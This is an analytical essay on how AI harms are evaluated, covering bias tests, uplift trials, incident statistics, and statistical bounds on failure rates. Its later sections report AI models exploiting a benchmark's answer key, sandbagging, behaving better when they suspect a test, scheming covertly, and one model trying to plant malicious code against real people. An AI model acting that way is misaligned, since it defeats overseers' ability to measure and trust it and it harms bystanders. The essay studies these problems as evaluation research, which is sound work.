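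Fairness and catastrophic-risk evaluations usually have to test a stand-in for the real use or user. A fairness test may use a puzzle about a physician and a secretary in place of the stories and letters that people ask a chatbot to write, and a catastrophic-risk test may use a student in a laboratory in place of a terrorist. The evaluator then needs a reason to think the result carries over to the real case.

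### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

Many tests of bias consist of short puzzles that few people would put to a chatbot. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call these "trick tests" and compare them with "RUTEd" (realistic use and tangible effects) evaluations. They studied one kind of bias, the tendency to link an occupation with a gender, in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

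Their short tests used two kinds of prompt. One came from WinoBias, the pronoun test that developers often reuse for other purposes. In one example, the model was told that a physician hired a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients, and had to identify who "he" was. The researchers then checked whether it did worse when the pronoun was "she". The other kind of prompt gave the model an occupation and the word "is", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the next word would be male or female.

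For the realistic tests, the researchers asked each model to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, descriptions of a product's imaginary users, and reading exercises for people learning English. They collected at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations and counted the pronouns to see whether each text was about a male or a female character.

They scored the results in three ways. In the table, m and f are the shares of an occupation's texts that are about male and female characters, s is the share that fits the occupation's stereotype, and a is the share that goes against it. Half of the occupations employ mostly men and half mostly women.

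| Measure (averaged over occupations) | Formula | A model that always follows the stereotype | A model that writes only about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | s − a | 1 | 0 |
| Neutrality | Size of m − f, ignoring the sign | 1 | 1 |
| Skew | m − f | 0 | −1 |

Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three short tests. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), whereas a model picked at random from the three would be least biased in three on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern, so a buyer who chose a model by its short-test scores would have done no better than chance.

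With only nine comparisons, a short test that picks the right model half the time would get two or fewer right about 9% of the time. The comparisons also overlap, because several measures use the same texts. The models are old, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of taking them from users. The study is a good reason not to assume that a short test predicts bias in real use, but it doesn't prove that no short test could.

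Results also differed among the realistic tasks. The Llama model with the least skew in bedtime stories did not have the least skew in user sketches or English exercises. A realistic test is therefore realistic for only one use. Lum and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a separate test for each context. A hospital with one product could do that, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have to choose which uses to test.

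### Letting people use the product

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to observe people using AI products. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of its ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application was meant to do at least one of three tasks: discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals or plan trips.

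NIST tested them at three levels. In model testing, it sent a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday goal, such as planning a meal around their own dietary restrictions. They sent as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Field testing covers the human interaction that most evaluations leave out, and NIST expects it to show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does good or harm.

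NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so only comparisons along a row make sense.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
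| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than tests with people did, and made the meal planner look much worse. A developer therefore can't correct a scripted test by applying a standard adjustment for real use. The scores from tests with people also include questionnaire answers, but if one counts only the annotators' judgements, the fixed prompts still give the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third.

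In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, so good results with ordinary users could not have lowered it. Those prompts are eight requests about food for a Fourth of July party, one of which asks for burgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Using the highest level makes sense for a warning system but not for estimating what ordinary users experience.

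The people in the field tests also disagreed with the annotators who later read their conversations. The risk scores based on their questionnaire answers were lower than the annotators' scores for the trip planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56), but higher for the television guide (5.00 against 3.58). Perhaps viewers can tell better than annotators whether a detail has spoiled a series, while travellers may not notice a wrong direction until the day of the trip.

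ARIA's field testers were still following instructions, and some of the tasks were stand-ins. NIST told the red team that plot spoilers represented other information an application should withhold, including private and dangerous information. An application that protects the ending of a television series might still reveal someone's address, and the pilot's three scenarios could not test whether it would. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations.

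Tests with people remain rare. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It found wide agreement that studies of people yield valuable evidence, though technical researchers tended to value such studies less. Researchers also lacked time, money and access to participants. Most respondents came through a conference that brings the disciplines together, so the survey may have missed researchers with the least interest in other disciplines' methods.

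### When the language changes

Government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, ran a joint exercise in which participants from nine jurisdictions tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied with both, so its errors could be mistaken for differences in safeguards between languages.

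The participants also concluded that translations need to suit the local culture. A literal translation of an American prompt may be something no Telugu speaker would ask.

These results matter to both fairness and frontier-risk researchers, but they would use them differently. Suppose a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests in English and 90% in a language that 1% of its users speak. If both groups of users make forbidden requests at the same rate, the average refusal rate is 98.9%. A fairness researcher would see that speakers of the smaller language get worse protection, and that the developer should find out how this affects them. A frontier-risk researcher would judge the safeguards by the 90% rate, because an attacker with a translation program can use whichever language works best.

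### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't randomly sample future bioterrorists, so they recruit other people to test whether a model would help an attacker. In a randomised uplift trial, they randomly choose which participants get the model. The control group gets the help that an attacker would have anyway, usually an internet search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and assessors who don't know who had the model judge the results. Uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the risk ratio p₁ ÷ p₀, where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the success rate without it.

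The largest such trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus, using a harmless one. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Neither group received training in the techniques.

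The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either lowering or raising the chance of success substantially. If the true rate without AI were 6.6%, the rate with it could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

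On partial progress, however, the people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely on this evidence, and a very large one in the tasks tested seems unlikely.

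The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written questions or programming tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies tested novices on biology tasks, but they would give an evaluator very different estimates of the danger.

### Whom the participants stand for

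Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, but not to attackers. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, who answered advertisements around Boston and were paid by the hour. Their work was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock and didn't have to hide. It was harder in others, because they worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help, and had little reason to persist when a task went badly. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

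These conditions applied to both groups, but they can still bias the result. A trial that supplies equipment and materials will underestimate the uplift if AI is most useful for finding them. It will overestimate how much the advice matters if most attackers would give up at that stage, however good the advice.

Researchers can at least specify whose use a test is meant to represent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights that set a maximum level of training for participants for each type of weapon and, except for nuclear weapons, a minimum. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the field. Each participant received the life story and motives of an imaginary attacker and wrote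 a plan for an attack. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The study used three groups to measure two kinds of uplift. One group planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it is sound in principle. The measure of second-day improvement is weaker because no group spent a second day revising without the model, and people may improve a plan just by having more time.

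The study also addressed a narrower question than the laboratory trial. The graders had to estimate a plan's chance of success because nobody could try it, and a plan that impresses an expert may fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out.

Replacing novices with specialists would not make a test representative. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 5% to 25% and specialists' from 60% to 70%. A test of specialists would find the higher success rate, 70%, but it would show an uplift of only 10 percentage points and miss the 20-point uplift among novices, who may be far more numerous. An evaluator who wants to know how much danger the model adds needs to test both groups and roughly estimate how many people in each would try.

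Recent evidence suggests that scientists are a concern as well as novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the people Anthropic blocked over possible biological weapons work were scientists. A trial of undergraduates is weak evidence of what a model adds to scientists' abilities.

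But the scientists may not have been attackers. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether their research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Even when a developer observes real attackers, it may be unable to tell them from harmless users. It also observes only the attackers its monitoring catches, who may be less careful than the rest.

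### From the task to the threat

A trial also serves as evidence about later models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported a reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND read the trial's laboratory notebooks and AI conversations, concentrating on one task that began with a step on the computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as getting that step right, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

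The notebooks, however, showed that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The trial's result therefore seems to depend partly on the models used that summer. The reanalysis doesn't show how many more people would have finished if they had been given good advice, since some who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

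Trials take too long to repeat for every model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the people who ran the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, during which the developers released four leading models. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download. He also stresses that the trial covers one threat, novices doing laboratory work, and may overestimate or underestimate what AI would do outside the trial.

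Even a perfect estimate for novices would leave a gap between the trial's tasks and an attack. The trial did not require anyone to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a working project, and it could not require anyone to hurt people. Researchers have to judge how far the results carry over to an attack. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. In other words, they thought most of the uplift would not carry over to the threat.

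That estimate is useful because it makes the last step explicit, so others can challenge it, but it is still an opinion. Specialists and practised forecasters expected the trial to find success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the real rates were much lower. Those predictions could be checked against the trial's results, but no experiment can check a forecast of how uplift translates into outbreaks.

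### What incident counts leave out

Evaluators can avoid stand-ins by counting harmful incidents involving real users. But Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such counts don't measure a system's safety unless evaluators also know how many opportunities it had to go wrong (its exposure).

Their main example is self-driving cars. Suppose one company reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles and another reports 20 in 10 million. The second company had twice as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. But if its cars drove only on quiet roads in good weather, even the rates don't show which system drives better.

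American data on self-driving cars have both problems. Companies testing in California reported how often their systems disengaged and how many miles they drove, but they chose different routes and conditions. The national road-safety agency collects crash reports without adjusting for mileage, and some reports are incomplete, unverified or about the same crash. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars as stronger evidence, because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo had the mileage data for such a study but also an interest in the result.

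They object to using the reports to rank companies. A regulator can still use the reports to spot a new fault, and one crash is enough to show that a certain kind of crash can happen. But before ranking companies, an evaluator should specify the ability in question, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data came about and what the comparison is with.

The same reasoning applies to reports of AI misuse. Suppose a developer faces 100 attempts at serious misuse in one year and detects 10% of them, then faces 50 the next year and detects 60%. The number of incidents it detects rises from 10 to 30, although the number of attempts has halved. A rising count could also mean that the product has more users or that attackers have found it more useful.

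A developer can often estimate how common an ordinary social harm is. If users report 300 insulting replies and the developer knows that the chatbot wrote 100 million, it can calculate the rate of reported insults. It can then check a random sample of replies to estimate how many insults went unreported. For secret attempts to build a weapon, it has no comparable list to sample from.

### Populations that nobody can sample

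When evaluators can sample a population, they can correct for an unrepresentative test. The imaginary chatbot from earlier answers 2% of questions wrongly for 90% of its users and 12% wrongly for the rest. A field test with equal numbers from each group would find an error rate of 7%. If the developer knows each group's real share of use, it can weight the results by those shares and get the true rate of 3%. This works if the people tested behave like the rest of their group. The developer can check that after release by sampling real conversations, as far as its users' privacy allows.

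For rare attackers, both parts of the calculation are missing. Nobody knows what share of them are students, scientists or government employees, and no trial has measured how each group would perform when it intended to cause harm. The population also changes with the model, because someone who would never attempt a difficult project might try once a model made it look easy. Even a complete list of past attackers would therefore leave out some future ones.

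Frontier-risk evaluators therefore specify an attacker in a threat model and can try to give participants at least that attacker's advantages. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers' tests should match both the likely misuse actors and the expected use. If well-supported participants still fail, that is stronger evidence of safety than failure by a typical sample of users, but it applies only to attackers who are no more capable or persistent than the participants.

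Both the fairness and catastrophic-risk communities need to study some people who are easy to sample and others who are hard to sample. Scams and routine cyberattacks are common enough to leave many traces, so researchers can study at least some of the people behind them. Some victims of social harms, however, are missing from a product's records. If someone stops using a chatbot because it misunderstands her dialect, the next month's conversations won't include her, and the measured error rate may fall as a result. Researchers could still find her by surveying people who don't use the chatbot, but a survey would be unlikely to find someone planning an attack.

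## What a reassuring result can show

A test can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Frontier-risk researchers worry most about missed dangers, because one overlooked ability could lead to thousands of deaths, and they want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Researchers of social harms worry about missed discrimination, but they also study the people harmed by false alarms, such as the defendants COMPAS wrongly rated high-risk. Both groups need to know how much a clean result shows, which is usually less than it appears to.

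### One success and many failures

A model that breaks into a computer once has shown that it can. If it fails 1,000 times, a different prompt, a better tool or another day of computing might still have worked, so no number of failures proves that the model lacks the ability, although many failures can make that more likely.

Evaluators have to know how a model succeeded before they can say what it is able to do. While taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues note in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that the resulting score reflects skill at exploiting the benchmark as well as at research.

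The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a clearer success in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

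*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

The result says less about attacks on real companies. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that limit it:

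- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
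- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services to manage logins, as most organisations do.

Most of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Others, such as the lack of a human guide, made it harder. AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. These conditions limit how far the results generalise, but the models still broke into a network that its builders had tried to secure.

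GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much harder to interpret, because they might reflect a lack of ability, the wrong tools or too little computing power. An earlier test of GPT-6 Astra shows how easily people could read too much into a failure. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its targets differed from AISI's, so both results can be right. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's test that Astra could not break into a hardened network would have had to change their mind in December.

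A model's failure on a test is better evidence that it can't do the real task when the test is easier than that task. Until April 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A model that fails there, after a serious attempt to help it, is unlikely to succeed against strong defences. But a model that fails on Zero Energy might still succeed against the many companies with weaker defences.

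### The arithmetic of zero failures

When evaluators want to know how often something goes wrong, a test with no failures at least lets them put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

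| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would produce in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure and then answers a billion queries, its developer can't rule out 3 million failures, though the true number could be zero. The 3 million comes from an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The bound means only that, if the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such 1,000-trial tests would have no failures.

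Even this bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the queries and the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 trials are really 100 prompts tried ten times each, and failures cluster on a few prompts, the bound is closer to 3%. Forecasts from near-failures can support stronger conclusions from the same number of trials, but they need extra assumptions about how the risk behaves beyond the test.

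Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Coverage mattered here because searching the original transcripts again would not have found the fourth incident.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. These four also came from tests built by one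 partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

AISI allows for this problem when it uses an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests. It checks the monitor against cases people found by hand, and it describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

### When the group is too small

The same arithmetic applies to a fairness audit. Suppose 0.5% of our imaginary chatbot's users write in a particular dialect. A random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 50 of theirs. If readers find no wrong answers in those 50, the upper bound on the rate of wrong answers is 3/50, or 6%. If everyone else gets wrong answers 2% of the time, speakers of this dialect could get them three times as often.

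Finding a few errors might also be inconclusive. Statistical power is a test's chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the true error rate for the group is 6%, and the auditor reports a problem only if a count at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time at the ordinary rate of 2%. With 50 conversations, that requires at least four wrong answers. The chance of seeing four or more is only about 35%, so the audit would miss a threefold gap about two times in three.

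With 130 conversations from the group, the power would rise to about 80%. A random sample would need 26,000 conversations to include that many. The auditor can avoid most of this work by deliberately sampling people who use the dialect, if the developer knows who they are or can recognise the dialect reliably.

An audit that counts "no significant difference" as a pass rewards the developer for collecting too little data. A rule that reversed the burden of proof might require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the group's error rate is below 4%. The developer could meet that standard with 75 conversations if every answer were right, but would need more if it found any errors. Fifty conversations would be too few even with no errors.

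Many benchmark papers do not give readers enough information to make these calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When a model does not show what it would do

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a flaw shared by every trial, such as weak elicitation. If evaluators try a poor method 1,000 times without success, the 3/n bound applies only to that method, and someone with a better one may succeed on the first try.

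A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging". An evaluator sees the same wrong answers whether a model is holding back or lacks the ability. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's work, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. That finding dates from December 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Also in December 2025, AISI published an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

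Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects tests of propensity in particular. A model that misbehaves in ordinary use may behave well when it suspects a test. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

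Suppose a model says it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 clean trials. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 trials are evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper bound on its misbehaviour rate would then be 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. The bound could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

But a high rate of suspicion does not show that the results are wrong. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may suspect a test in ordinary use too. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These signs are more worrying than suspicion alone, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic said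 almost nothing about which way the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call that missing quantity the "evaluation differential", which is the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer will accept up to 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model passes the test even though it exceeds the developer's limit.

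They prove that an overall average can't reveal the difference between how often a model misbehaves on tasks that look like tests and on tasks that look like ordinary use. Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of each. A model that misbehaves on every ordinary-looking task and on none of the others averages 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time on both kinds.

How much damage a differential does depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

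| Claim drawn from a test | What remains if behaviour differs in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | Still true under the conditions of the test |
| The model does this 5% of the time | True of the test, but weak evidence about ordinary use |
| The model does this less than 10% of the time, so it is safe to release | Possibly false, if tests suppress the behaviour |

Tests for dangerous abilities often support the claim in the top row. Most reassurance about a model's propensities falls in the bottom row, which is the most vulnerable kind.

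The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming had also made the model more aware of its situation, so at least part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

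Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators repeat the same task in a setting built to resemble ordinary use, ask independent raters whether they can tell the two settings apart, and then remove suspicious cues one at a time. OpenAI's simulated deployments, which looked almost as natural to GPT-5.2 as real conversations, are one way to build such a setting. But a model may notice cues that the raters miss. Some tasks also have no natural counterpart, and for those the claim about ordinary use stays undetermined. So far Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied their method only to published incidents and have not themselves measured how behavior differs between the two settings.

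Here too, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

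Good behaviour in an evaluation is more open to dispute than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated.

### Audits that a company can steer

Vishwarupe and colleagues worry that a developer could define "ordinary use" in whatever way makes its model look best. Bias audits have a similar weakness if the audited company chooses the data or the measure.

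A hiring tool that selects 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another has an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. But with 200 applicants from each group per month, the ratio would reach 0.8 or above by chance in about 32% of months. A company that can pick the best of five months has about an 86% chance of finding one that passes. The company benefits from repeated tries, as an attacker does, even though every number it submits is genuine.

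Choosing the measure can be even easier, and it doesn't require falsifying anything. A company could report our chatbot's impact ratio of 0.90 and leave out the sixfold gap in wrong answers, or pick whichever definition of fairness its tool meets.

An auditor can prevent much of this by choosing the data and measures before anyone sees the results, and by publishing all the results. Similar rules would help with tests for catastrophic risk, where developers also choose many of the methods. But they would not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, so an honest evaluator with a well-chosen sample could still get a misleading result.

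### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic faces all of these problems when it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this argument in eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed.

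The support for that second claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models badly, and an alignment assessment of the current ones. Some of this evidence is weak on its own. The experiments, for instance, support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each miss a problem 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time, but that figure could rise to 20% if evaluation awareness defeats both checks together. Anthropic lists as limitations of its assessment that the models may have more evaluation awareness than it believes, and stronger covert abilities.

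In October, three researchers at METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

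The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who saw only the public report would therefore have had reason to be more reassured than the reviewers were.

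Whether a reassuring result applies to later models depends on the argument behind the conclusion. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, that reassurance doesn't extend to a more capable model. A method that could reliably detect misalignment would still be useful.

The review is itself limited because it was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

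A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks from automating AI research and drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the difficulty is more general, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. Outside reviewers can still find gaps in a company's argument, as METR did, but they can't certify safety because the methods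 for doing so don't exist.

### The price of caution

If no test can prove that a danger is absent, a developer required to prove it could never release anything, so a workable rule has to set a tolerable level of risk. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 queries, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it happens less than once in a billion queries takes about 3 billion such trials, so the developer will have to rely on other evidence, such as the model's failure at an easier step that every attacker would have to complete.

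OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below that level. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reports that the company suspended internal development work that lacked the newly required security controls. AISI's results in December supported the Critical rating, so the warning about Astra's abilities was correct.

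Whether it is worth delaying every model that a cautious test flags depends partly on how often dangerous models would cause disasters. Suppose 20 out of 400 models are dangerous, and the test flags 19 of them along with 38 of the 380 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the alarms are false. If each alarm causes a delay that costs $1 billion, the delays cost $57 billion. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $500 billion and a delay always prevents it. If one in ten dangerous models would have caused a disaster, the delays prevent an average of $950 billion in losses and are easily worth it. If only one in 1,000 would have, they prevent an average of $9.5 billion in losses, which is less than they cost.

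The case for precaution therefore depends on how often a dangerous ability leads to an actual disaster, which nobody knows. Frontier-risk researchers can reply that some losses, such as human extinction, cannot sensibly be given a monetary value and leave no chance to recover. That is a good reason to accept many false alarms, but false alarms still do harm, because delays can hold back useful medicines and restrictions can hamper network defenders.

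Frontier-risk researchers tend to count the deaths that a missed danger could cause, and then the benefits lost to delay. Researchers of social harms tend to count harms to identifiable people and ask who suffers from a mistake in either direction. Those questions also apply to developers' safeguards against catastrophe. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

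Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its monitoring correctly flags 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. A frontier-risk evaluator will want to know about the ten missed attackers, and a social-harms evaluator will want to know who was wrongly flagged. If speakers of one dialect hold 5% of the accounts but make up half of those wrongly flagged, about 1% of them are wrongly flagged and get worse service, compared with about 0.05% of other users. An auditor who checked 100 of their accounts at random would have a 37% chance of finding no wrongly flagged accounts.

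## Who defines the harm, and whether scores track it

A test can include the right people and enough trials and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers who study social harms expect people to disagree about what counts as a harm, and they want those affected to help define it. Frontier-risk researchers mostly leave definitions to specialists and developers. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the effects of using a test bear on its validity, and AI evaluators now face the same dispute.

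### Who should settle a definition

Almost everyone agrees that a pandemic that kills millions is a catastrophe, but people often disagree about whether a joke demeans anyone. This partly explains the two communities' different habits.

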